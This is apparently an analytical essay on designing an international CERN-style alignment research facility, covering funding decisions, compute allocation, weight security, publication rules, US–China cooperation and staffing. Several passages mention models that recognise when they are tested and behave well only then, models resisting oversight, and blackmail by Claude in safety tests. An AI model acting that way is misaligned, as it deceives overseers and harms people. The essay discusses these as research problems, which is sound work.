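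The strategy doesn't commit anyone to pay for carrying it out. CERN's *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026) describes it as a scientific vision and leaves each project to a separate decision. The Council hopes to decide on the proposed FCC-ee collider by 2028, four years after the strategy update began. CERN plans to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2041, and the FCC-ee would start up five to seven years later.

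Individual experiments go through a different procedure. A team usually submits an expression of interest, then a letter of intent, then a full proposal, by which stage it must know roughly how much money, equipment, staff and accelerator time it needs. A committee of scientists assigns referees, who meet the team regularly and report back (CERN, *SPSC Review*). The committee then makes a recommendation, and a Research Board makes the final decision (CERN, *Experiment Committees*). For major upgrades to the LHC's detectors, CERN (2015) also required teams to compare larger and smaller versions of their designs, and had a separate group check the costs.

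After approval, CERN and the team sign a memorandum that sets out who is responsible for what. In CERN's *NA61 MoU*, for example, the team agreed to remove its detector at the end if necessary. The committee reviews every approved experiment once a year.

The LHC's two largest experiments were chosen through an early version of this process. Teams presented expressions of interest at a meeting in Evian in March 1992, and that autumn three of them submitted letters of intent for large general-purpose detectors. In 1993 the committee picked two of the three, ATLAS and CMS. With two experiments, each team could check the other's results, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012.

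### One machine and one theory

The physicists whose detector lost in 1993 had a strong reason to accept the decision, because there was only going to be one LHC. Nobody can divide a collider into smaller ones to suit each group. Physicists who want data have to agree on a machine, and governments know that without agreement nobody gets one.

Physicists also shared a theory, the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and forces. It implied that the Higgs boson, or something else playing the same role, would appear at energies the LHC could reach. They knew much less about what else they might find. Europhysics News (1992) described the LHC as a machine for discovery in completely new territory, with less clearly defined goals than its predecessor, the LEP collider.

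So CERN can choose well without knowing what an experiment will find, as long as it can compare designs, and the theory provides a way to do that. The 2026 strategy compares possible colliders by energy, collision rate and measurement precision. Physicists with opposite hunches about dark matter can accept the same comparison. For example, the 550 GeV version of LCF, a rival straight collider, would cost about as much as the FCC-ee and produce far fewer collisions at lower energies.

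Alignment researchers would have less need to compromise than physicists who share a collider. A cluster of 1,000 AI chips can run one enormous job or hundreds of small ones, so the facility could support rival approaches at the same time. A few things would be harder to share. For example, only one or two teams might get to work with a company's unfinished model before its release. The company could also refuse to lend the model for research that it found embarrassing, a problem CERN's committees don't face because no company owns their collider.

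Alignment has no equivalent of the Standard Model of particle physics. No accepted theory predicts what researchers would see inside a well-aligned model, or which measurement would show that they had succeeded. Researchers can rank methods by benchmark score, as Chen and colleagues did for ten known faults, but they must then argue about whether the benchmark measures anything important.

### The Human Brain Project

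Neuroscience had the same difficulty with the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose in January 2013 as one of two "flagships" that could each receive up to €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, had led the bid. He wanted to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer by building it up from detailed models of neurons, and in 2009 he had told an audience that this could be done within ten years.

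The Commission had held a competition between whole projects, each with its own leaders and plan. When Markram's bid won, much of the money went to his approach, although many neuroscientists thought too little was known about the brain to simulate it.

The dispute became public in 2014. The project's leaders wrote a plan for the next phase that cut 18 laboratories by removing a subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour. On 7 July more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, and hundreds more signed it later. They called the project too narrow and badly run, and asked for an independent review before the Commission renewed its funding. If the project couldn't be fixed, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers. They also threatened to boycott the part of the project that relied on outside partners.

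The project brought in Wolfgang Marquardt, who ran the Jülich research centre in Germany, as a mediator. His committee reported in March 2015 and agreed with much of the criticism. Markram chaired the project's main decision-making bodies and also sat on the advisory boards meant to scrutinise his work. Some of the people who allocated the money also received it. The committee advised the project to bring back cognitive neuroscience, make more realistic promises about simulation and concentrate on tools that other scientists could use.

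The project did most of this. A larger board replaced the three-person executive committee that Markram had led, and an open call brought in new teams for cognitive neuroscience. The project ended in September 2023, having cost about €600 million. Nobody had simulated a whole human brain by then, but the project's researchers had published thousands of papers and mapped some 200 areas of the human brain in a detailed atlas. They had also built computers modelled on neurons, a shared online platform called EBRAINS, and computer models of individual patients' brains, which French hospitals were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery.

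These results are useful, and most came from the broader programme the critics had asked for. It is harder to say whether the project was worth its cost, because the same €600 million would have paid for many ordinary grants, which would also have produced papers and tools.

An alignment facility could easily repeat the mistake. Its founders would probably recruit a famous researcher to attract staff and money, and that person would arrive with a favourite approach. CERN avoids much of the problem by having people outside an experiment judge it. That would be harder in a field as small as AI safety, because many qualified referees would be competing with the applicants, working with them, or employed by the company that made the model under study.

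### Large and small teams

Even a well-run collaboration might choose safer ideas than independent researchers would. The best-known evidence is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019). It examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and measured whether each replaced the work it built on or added to it.

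Their measure, the disruption index, uses later citations. If later authors cite a paper but ignore the sources it cites, the paper has probably replaced those sources. If they cite it together with its sources, it has probably developed an existing idea. The formula is:

D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later works that cite only the paper, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and C is the number that cite only the sources. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the sources, D is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. D ranges from −1, for work that only develops earlier ideas, to 1, for work that completely replaces them.

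Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. As teams went from one member to 50, the average paper fell 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking, the average patent 30 and the average software project 50. Papers by one author were 72% more likely than papers by five to be among the most disruptive 5%, but about equally likely to be among the most cited. The subject of the research explained only a small part of the difference, and most of the difference remained when they compared the same people's work in smaller and larger teams.

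The measure has serious weaknesses. Most papers score close to zero, so a large change in percentile can represent a very small change in D. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) pointed out that longer reference lists push D towards zero, because later authors are more likely to cite at least one item on a long list. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

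Missing data also distort the index. A paper with no recorded references scores 1, because the database lists no sources that later papers could cite alongside it. Holst and colleagues (2024) found that such records could account for the decline in disruption that Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 using the same index. Park and colleagues dispute this. The criticism concerns change over time more than team size, but it is still a good reason not to take the 70 percentiles literally.

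A large institution can also contain small teams. Thousands of physicists sign an ATLAS paper because it takes thousands of them to build and run the detector. Alignment research seldom needs that many people, and in Wen and colleagues' study, AI agents even ran the experiments. Wu and colleagues' data stop in 2014, so they can't show whether three people with a hundred agents behave like a small team or a large one. The agents tended to converge on the same few methods, which suggests that such a group could behave like a large team.

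### Do alignment researchers agree on priorities?

The most ambitious attempt at a common agenda is the Singapore Consensus. Its first edition came out of an April 2025 conference with participants from 11 countries. It divided safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of American and Chinese companies and of several government safety institutes.

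The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers don't prevent. It also has a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Casper and Mindermann give three sets of research priorities that recent events have made critical: preventing misuse, especially in cyberattacks and sexual imagery; making open-weight models safer; and finding better ways to test and control models that resist oversight, including models that recognise when they are being tested. Only the third set is mainly alignment research, so a facility that followed the whole list would spend much of its money on other problems.

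Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement among experts, but their method made agreement likely. They combined proposals from earlier reports, sent a draft to the participants and revised it several times to bring out points of broad consensus. Participants could all get their own subject onto the list without removing anyone else's. The result covers seven areas of policy, from biological weapons to mental health, with several urgent topics in each. A facility's director would still have to divide the compute among research topics, for example by deciding whether interpretability should get 10% or 40%.

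The list also favours subjects that rivals can safely share. Casper and Mindermann suggest that competing countries and companies could cooperate on risk evaluations, risk-management standards and ways of verifying commitments, because they lose little by sharing this work. The governments running a joint facility would find it easy to agree on such subjects. The facility might then neglect new training methods, which could do more for alignment but would also reveal more about how to build strong models.

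Researchers agree much less when they have to compare specific proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions based largely on real projects. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

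Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% where the first researcher reported strong confidence. In every other group it stayed between 42% and 59%, so discussion helped only when it left people confident. Researchers reported strong confidence in only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion.

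To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time. Both figures apply only to pairs chosen because the difference looked clear, so they don't measure how often experts agree in general.

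Recordings of the discussions showed that in 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A facility could prevent many of these mistakes by giving referees more time. It would have more trouble with the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Physicists can often use a calculation to settle disputes about how something will behave, but alignment researchers usually have to run the experiment.

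A real committee might agree more often, for three reasons. The same model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out the weaker ones, so many pairs were probably close in quality. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal. The researchers also sometimes judged work outside their specialty.

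Low agreement isn't limited to safety research, though. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared AI-written proposals with proposals based on published papers. All three agreed on only 5% to 12% of the pairs. If each had chosen at random among a win, a tie and a loss, all three would have agreed about 11% of the time.

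AI models can't yet settle these arguments. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested in August, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen preference in 60% of the 92 pairs, and the others were close to chance. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed several models' answers. More time to reason raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. It reached 69% on pairs that answered different questions, which suggests that some of its errors came from misjudging how well a proposal answered its question rather than how good the research would be.

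A facility could use such a model to find errors or earlier work that referees had missed. Using it to choose the research would mostly replace the referees' unreliable judgments with the model's, which are also unreliable.

### Three ways to divide the compute

Governments probably shouldn't choose individual projects. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that states with too much influence over programme funding would favour their own industries. In their plan for CFG, member states decide high-level strategy and appoint the executive director, with votes partly weighted by how much each state invests. The director and staff handle everyday decisions. The compute must still be divided, and different methods of dividing it suit different kinds of research.

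Suppose a facility has 1,000 chips, which provide about 8.8 million GPU-hours a year. A team wants 830,000 GPU-hours, almost a tenth of the total, to train a cross-layer transcoder for Kimi K3 and look for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. This would cost about $10 million. Supporters want a way to check models whose answers testers can't trust, while critics would rather use the compute to question the model.

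**Committee review** is closest to CERN's method. Suppose five referees gave the transcoder 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2, an average of 3.4. It would lose to a competing proposal to extend an existing set of tests that scored 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.8. The committee would have chosen a project that nobody dislikes over one that two referees consider outstanding. If a supporter who gave the transcoder 5 had replaced one of the sceptics, it would have averaged 4.0 and won. With agreement as low as Baig and colleagues found, the choice of referees could often decide the result.

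The committee could reduce this problem by letting referees discuss the proposals and report their confidence before they vote. It could also follow CERN's practice of asking for smaller versions of a design. The great advantage of a committee is that the losing team and the governments paying for the facility can see how it reached its decision, which matters when a project uses a tenth of the year's compute.

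**Programme directors** would have much more freedom. Under CFG's plan, a candidate would spend three months refining a programme and defending it to the facility's leaders and independent experts. An approved programme would run for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed points. The director could award grants and choose partners without asking a committee each time.

A director who believed in the transcoder could fund it even if most of the field disagreed. A good director would probably start with a 9-billion-parameter model, which takes thousands of GPU-hours, and compare the results with those from ordinary questioning. If the transcoder found nothing extra, the director could stop within weeks and give the compute to another team. A sceptical director would never start, so the facility would need several directors with different views. The Human Brain Project shows how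 much damage one powerful leader can do, so the facility would also need to replace directors when they were wrong.

CFG's limit of five to seven years seems long for alignment research because models and methods change several times a year. The evidence for the approach is also mostly American and historical. Petropoulos and colleagues say it is too early to judge ARIA and SPRIN-D, the British and German agencies that have copied it.

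The facility could also keep **a reserved share for small projects**. If it set aside 10% of its compute and limited each project to 10,000 GPU-hours, it could support about 88 projects a year. A trial on the 9-billion-parameter model would qualify, but the full transcoder wouldn't, because it would use nearly the whole reserve. Staff could check that each proposal was safe and feasible, then choose by lottery if there were too many. When referees agree barely more often than chance, ignoring their rankings loses little and saves them weeks of reading.

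Large scientific facilities already do something similar, usually with a director making the choice. At the US Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, a programme called INCITE allocates about 60% of the time by peer review, and the centres' directors control a smaller share that they often use for trial projects. In 1995 Robert Williams, who ran the Hubble telescope's science institute, used his reserved time to point the telescope at an almost empty patch of sky for ten days. The picture showed about 3,000 galaxies, though some prominent astronomers had expected it to show very little. People remember the picture because it succeeded. Most speculative projects would fail, but with 88 small projects a year, the facility could tolerate that.

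Results from small projects may not carry over to the largest models, so a reserved share couldn't replace the other methods. But it would let the transcoder's team return to the committee with results. The referees could then examine what the method had found that ordinary questioning had missed, and spend less time arguing about what they expected it to find.

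## Could it keep frontier models secure and still publish its findings?

Under its founding convention, CERN does no work for military requirements, and its results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". Publishing carries little risk for CERN because its experiments require a 27-kilometre collider, which nobody can steal or obtain by reading its papers. An AI model, by contrast, is a file. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, and a hostile government could use it for hacking or weapons research.

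The facility could keep a model's weights secret and still publish what it learned from them, as AI companies already do. Kutasov and colleagues explained how Anthropic reduced blackmail by Claude in tests, and nobody could rebuild Claude from their paper. But some findings would reveal how a company trains its models, or how to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers would also learn these things on the job, whether or not they published them.

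### How secure would it have to be?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for measuring a developer's security. Its five levels are defined by the kind of attacker the developer could stop. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 is meant to stop a leading state that has made stealing the weights a top priority. The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

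Developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This is one person's estimate, and companies may have improved since, but it fits what Anthropic said when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic meant the new measures to stop most criminals and other non-state groups, but didn't expect them to stop a state that specifically targeted it.

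Level 5 is still mostly a plan. The first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems to that level. A government that helped the facility reach level 5 would probably want a say in who could enter, which would be difficult to arrange if twenty other governments also owned the facility.

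A facility that held copies of the weights would have to be at least as secure as the companies that lent them. It would also be a more attractive target, since one break-in could expose four or five developers' models.

Hiring staff from many countries would make the models harder to secure. Governments protect secrets partly by vetting people, and each can vet its own citizens far better than foreigners. Some employees would have families in countries whose governments might press them for information. Leak investigations could also be slow. CERN's premises are legally inviolable, so Swiss and French police need its consent to enter. A facility with the same status would have to agree with its host countries beforehand on who investigates leaks.

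In a later report, RAND warns that know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep the weights on a few secure servers, but the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND doesn't consider guarding them hopeless, and thinks most frontier developers may already take many of the basic precautions. But a facility's researchers would still remember what they had seen at work.

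Secrets also leaked from a joint uranium enrichment project. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together, and they set up a company called Urenco to do so. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, translated secret German documents while working for a Dutch subcontractor on the project. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used the designs to build the country's enrichment programme. The three governments were allies with common secrecy rules, but their project still relied on translators and subcontractors who could leak its secrets.

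### Research without a copy of the weights

The facility could avoid much of this risk by leaving the weights with the developers. Under structured access, a researcher writes an experiment, sends it to the developer's servers and gets back only the results, such as the activations from one part of the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, already does this for open-weight models that are too large for most universities to run. A company could offer the same access to a closed model while logging every request and limiting how much data leaves its servers. Researchers could then run evaluations, do most interpretability work and fine-tune the model, as long as the fine-tuned copies stayed on the servers too.

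The company would also see every experiment. It could learn what a test was meant to detect before the researchers had finished it, and train the next model to pass. Researchers now leave many experiments to AI agents, and the best agents run on their developers' servers. If the facility used Claude to study a Google model, Anthropic might be able to see the work, and Google would presumably refuse to allow this. The facility could run its agents on open-weight models, or use each company's agents only on that company's models.

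Companies are unlikely to offer unfinished checkpoints, training data and code over a network, but the facility's staff could study them at the developer's site. The US Census Bureau has a similar arrangement for confidential tax and business records. Economists with an approved project swear to keep the data secret for life and work in secure rooms. Officials check their results before anything leaves, and the economists still publish their papers.

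A visiting team could do nearly everything an in-house team can, including the kind of training experiments that Kutasov and colleagues ran. But the company would choose the visitors and decide how long they stayed. A team at OpenAI also couldn't run its experiment on a Claude checkpoint. Drug researchers get around a similar limit by first agreeing on a protocol, which doctors at several hospitals follow separately before pooling the results. The facility could likewise send teams to several companies with the same protocol.

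A facility with **separate zones** would have an open area where visitors from any country could work on open-weight models and publish freely. Borrowed weights would be kept in a restricted area, on computers with no outside connection, and only staff approved by the lenders could enter. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, has a similar mix. Its weapons scientists share a giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, with outside scientists who study subjects such as astrophysics.

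Much of the interpretability research could happen in the open zone. The restricted zone would be for comparing unfinished models from different companies. This design would need the strongest security of the three, because it is the only one in which the facility holds closed weights. It would also waste some compute. If 300 of the facility's 1,000 chips were in the restricted zone, researchers in the open zone couldn't use them when they were idle.

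### When to publish

These arrangements protect the weights, but the facility would also need rules for publishing its findings. The best-known rule for fast publication comes from the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its leaders met in Bermuda in February 1996 and agreed to put new stretches of sequence into public databases before writing papers about them, preferably within 24 hours. They also discouraged patents on the data.

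Releasing data quickly became a condition of taking part. German funders had wanted to give German companies about three months' early access, but dropped the plan when other members objected. The threat of exclusion worked because any country that left would have lost its place in the most famous project in biology. An alignment facility would have similar power over its members only if it had models or compute that they couldn't get elsewhere.

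Genome sequencing also provides unusually good evidence that openness helps later research. A private company, Celera, sequenced the genome too and sold access to its data. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that were public from the start with genes that only Celera had sequenced at first. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, but they reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20–30%.

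The facility could apply the Bermuda rule to tests that don't need to stay secret, interpretability software, and failed experiments. Companies lose little when others use these, and a record of failures would save other researchers from repeating them. The rule would work badly for findings that could reveal trade secrets or help someone do harm. It was written for human DNA sequences, which carried little risk of either.

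Some findings are sensitive only for a time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, tells the maker about a flaw first and normally publishes it after 90 days. The facility could do the same when it finds a flaw in a released model. If a paper would help rivals build stronger models, a delay of about six months might be enough, because open-weight models catch up with frontier models in roughly that time. But other developers' models would remain unfixed during a delay, so the facility should tell their safety teams well before publishing.

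Someone would have to decide which findings to hold back. This went badly in biology in 2011, after teams in the Netherlands and the United States made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details. Three months later, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice, unanimously on one paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. The journals published both in full in 2012. The Dutch government also made Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, get an export licence before he sent the final paper to the journal. Most of this argument took place after the experiments were over, when the scientists' careers depended on the outcome. A facility should decide what it will publish before a project starts.

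Suppose a team finds a pattern of activations that appears when a model recognises that it is being tested. Other developers could use the pattern to catch models that behave well only during tests. But a careless developer could train the pattern away without changing the behaviour, making the model look safer than it is. The reviewers might let the team publish its discovery and how often the method fails, but share the method itself only with developers' safety teams for the first six months.

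Companies would want to review papers too. Universities often let drug companies that sponsor their research take a month or two to read a paper and remove confidential information, but don't let them suppress the results. Access agreements with AI companies need to rule out suppression too. Otherwise a company could block a paper because it showed that the company's model was unsafe.

### What rivals have shared before

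Allies could run such a facility among themselves, but some supporters want China and the United States to work together in it. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how rivals have shared nuclear safety technology. One of its examples is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

The United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, because both countries would be safer if neither could start a war by accident. Early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Later locks were much more closely integrated with the weapons. When China asked for help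 with its locks in the 1990s, the United States refused.

Ding argues that complicated safety technology is harder to share because experts have to pass on much of it in person, which takes trust. American and Russian weapons scientists built that trust after the Cold War and worked together for years on protecting warheads and nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories also had contacts in the 1990s, but these ended amid accusations of Chinese spying. The two countries tried again in 2016 with a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since disrupted official contact, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. NTI held a meeting at the centre in July 2026 to keep unofficial expert talks going.

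Some alignment research can be published without revealing how a frontier model works. For example, a researcher can explain in a few pages why it helps to train a model on the reasons for good behaviour. Interpretability research on a closed frontier model is harder to publish securely, because researchers can't discuss it for long without discussing how the model works.

Cooperation can also end suddenly after decades. CERN had worked with Soviet and then Russian physicists since the 1960s. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their places in CERN's experiments. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory north of Moscow, although Ukraine objected. Members of the large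 LHC experiments also couldn't agree on how to list Russian institutes, so for about a year they posted papers online but didn't publish them in journals.

CERN had no secrets that its Russian researchers could take home, and they can still read its papers. But if a country withdrew from an alignment facility after its researchers had spent five years in the restricted zone, they would leave with detailed knowledge of several companies' models. Structured access limits the damage because researchers see only the results of approved experiments, and a developer can close their accounts the day their country withdraws.

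### What could rivals study together?

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical AI safety and ask what a country would risk by working on each with a rival. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It might expose other secrets, for example about weapons or power grids, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm. The researchers rated these risks using their own judgement, and they didn't weigh the benefits of each area.

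| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

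Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common way of reporting AI accidents. They are the easiest to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Bucknall and colleagues worry more about politics, since countries have sometimes used technical standards to favour their own companies. But governments can negotiate protocols without a laboratory, so this area adds little to the case for a facility.

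Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, for example that a developer used no more than a certain amount of compute to train it. Rivals can limit the check to facts they have agreed to disclose. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could fly surveillance planes over each other's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the plane first or supply its own. American and Soviet scientists had earlier worked together on ways to check compliance with limits on nuclear tests. With AI, an inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find such flaws.

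Evaluations are harder to share. To find out what a model can do, testers have to get its best performance, and other people can use the same methods to make models more useful. For example, researchers found some years ago that models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. Unlike tests for false or biased answers, tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking also require specialist knowledge that governments don't want to spread.

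Infrastructure includes both software and shared computing. People can use the same chips for safety research or for building something dangerous, and a partner could tamper with the system. Bucknall and colleagues classify an international research cluster as infrastructure and give CERN as one model for it, so the facility itself would belong to the area they rate as riskiest. One advantage they see in sharing is that partners on the same machine are more likely to notice what a rival is doing with it. They also say countries shouldn't rule out cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations just because it is harder.

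They don't rate interpretability, which would be one of the facility's main subjects. By the same four tests, the risk depends mostly on which model the researchers study. Little about an open-weight model is still secret, and many of the best are Chinese, so American researchers can already study a rival's work without permission. Research on a closed model would reveal details of its design to the researchers, and a method for finding a safeguard inside a model can also help someone disable it. Some interpretability findings could also help developers build stronger models. Rival countries could probably share tools and work together on open-weight models while keeping their research on closed models to themselves.

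Alignment tests fall between the evaluations that are easy to share and those that are hard to share. A test for deception or sycophancy needs no knowledge of weapons, so it should be among the easier ones. This would partly reconcile Bucknall and colleagues with Casper and Mindermann, who are more hopeful about rivals cooperating on evaluations. But a test loses much of its value if a developer in any member country can train on the questions. Members could agree on how to build a test and each write their own secret questions for it. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure environments where testers can keep their questions private while testing a model.

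Verification research might help the facility publish. When a team reports what it found inside a closed model, readers can't repeat the experiment and have to trust the team. A verifiable audit would prove mathematically that the reported result came from a particular model, without revealing the weights. Nobody can yet do this for a complicated experiment on a frontier model without a great deal of computation, but people in every member country would have a reason to want such audits.

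American and Chinese researchers are used to working together, though their governments cooperate far less. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner on American AI safety papers, but most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

### The American chip rule

A recent American rule would complicate Chinese participation. It was issued by BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a lot of compute to an organisation based in China or certain other countries. BIS says the rule is meant to stop people from using remote computing to get around the existing limits on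 shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster's legal guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. One Nvidia H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. A facility with 1,000 H200s could offer Chinese institutes up to three-quarters of its capacity before reaching the limit, while one with 10,000 could offer less than 8%. It isn't clear how officials would count a cluster that teams use in turn, since a Chinese team might have all of it for one night and none for the rest of the month.

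Splitting the facility between several countries wouldn't necessarily help, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Waiting to admit China until the chips had arrived might not help either, because a data centre that starts providing this much compute later on needs a licence when it does. Suppliers must also check their customers for Chinese ownership or control, so they might ask questions if the Chinese government had a vote on the facility's board.

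BIS considers applications case by case and could approve a safety project. The rule depends on where an organisation or its parent company is headquartered, so it might not affect a Chinese scientist on the facility's own payroll. But it could affect the choice of site. Singapore has hosted talks on AI safety with both American and Chinese participants, but it is one of five countries where most buyers of advanced chips now need a licence for any use. Companies based in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports.

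The rule makes a facility easier to run in one respect. In January 2025 the American government put the weights of closed models under export control, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. BIS said that May that it wouldn't enforce the January rule, and it has now abolished the category for weights, so an American company no longer needs a licence under that category to lend a model to a laboratory abroad. Because these changes all happened in less than two years, a company that lends weights to the facility should have an agreement covering what happens to the weights if the controls come back.

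## Could it recruit researchers and keep them?

A facility with good models and secure computers would still need people who know how to study the models. AI companies employ many of the best researchers and pay them far more than governments normally pay scientists. CERN and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) avoid part of this problem because they don't try to keep most of their scientists.

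### CERN's borrowed physicists

CERN employs few of the physicists who use it. Its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff, 35% of them on limited-term contracts. Most keep the laboratory running. *Opportunities to learn and work at CERN* (Jurcsó, 2025), a recruitment talk, lists jobs in robotics, civil engineering and cryogenics. Another 1,235 people were fellows and graduates, who come for a few years early in their careers. The largest group was the 12,639 users, scientists whose own universities and institutes pay them while they work on CERN's experiments.

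CERN has nearly five users for every member of staff. It spends most of its budget on machines and the people who run them, and it doesn't have to offer the users a career. It also has plenty of choice when it hires. In 2025 CERN had more than 21,000 applicants for staff jobs and took on 218 people. Over 18,000 applied to its graduate programme, and 482 joined.

An alignment facility couldn't count on attracting researchers the way CERN does. CERN doesn't have to compete with companies offering particle physicists a bigger collider. It also relies on hundreds of physics departments that already employ the physicists who use it, while a lot of alignment research happens in companies and small non-profits. To copy CERN's arrangement, governments would have to pay for alignment posts at universities and national institutes as well as for the facility.

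Member states also expect jobs for their own citizens. CERN has been trying to hire more people from under-represented members, whose share of new staff rose from 21% to 38% in 2025. It can do this without much loss when thousands of qualified engineers apply. McAleese counted only about 600 technical AI safety researchers worldwide, so a similar policy could force an alignment facility to turn down people it badly needed.

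### EMBL's nine-year limit

EMBL, a biology laboratory with six sites and funding from more than 20 states, employs most of its scientists directly, but only for a limited time. According to its *Group leader recruitment*, EMBL offers the heads of research groups, most of them in their first independent job, five-year contracts. They can stay for up to nine years if a scientific advisory committee reviews their work favourably.

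In return, EMBL pays for the group leader, a technician, about two PhD students and a year of a postdoctoral researcher's time, so a group of four or five people can work without outside grants. Central teams run the expensive equipment. EMBL credits the constant turnover with keeping people enthusiastic and willing to collaborate, but it makes this claim on a recruitment page, where it has reason to present turnover favourably.

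*The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* followed 2,284 researchers who finished there between 1997 and 2020. By 2021, 55% were still in academia, about half of them leading their own groups, and 14.5% were doing research in industry. Of those whose current jobs were known, 80% were in Europe and 11% in the United States. Recent leavers were less likely to become group leaders, but the proportions were similar at Stanford and several other universities.

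The study leaves out the group leaders, but *Alumni Impact Report 2017* (Miller and Hadley, 2017) describes a 2015 survey of former staff of all kinds. About 71% of respondents worked in academia or research institutes, and 83% lived in countries that belonged to EMBL or had links with it. Only a third of those invited replied, but they resembled EMBL's former staff as a whole in nationality, country and type of job.

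Some researchers who left EMBL changed the places they moved to. In 2000 Kai Simons and Francis Stewart moved to Dresden with their whole laboratories, and a former colleague told Miller and Hadley that they had drastically changed research at the technical university there. Paul Nurse, then head of the Francis Crick Institute in London, said EMBL had inspired the institute's plan to give early-career group leaders up to 12 years and then send them elsewhere.

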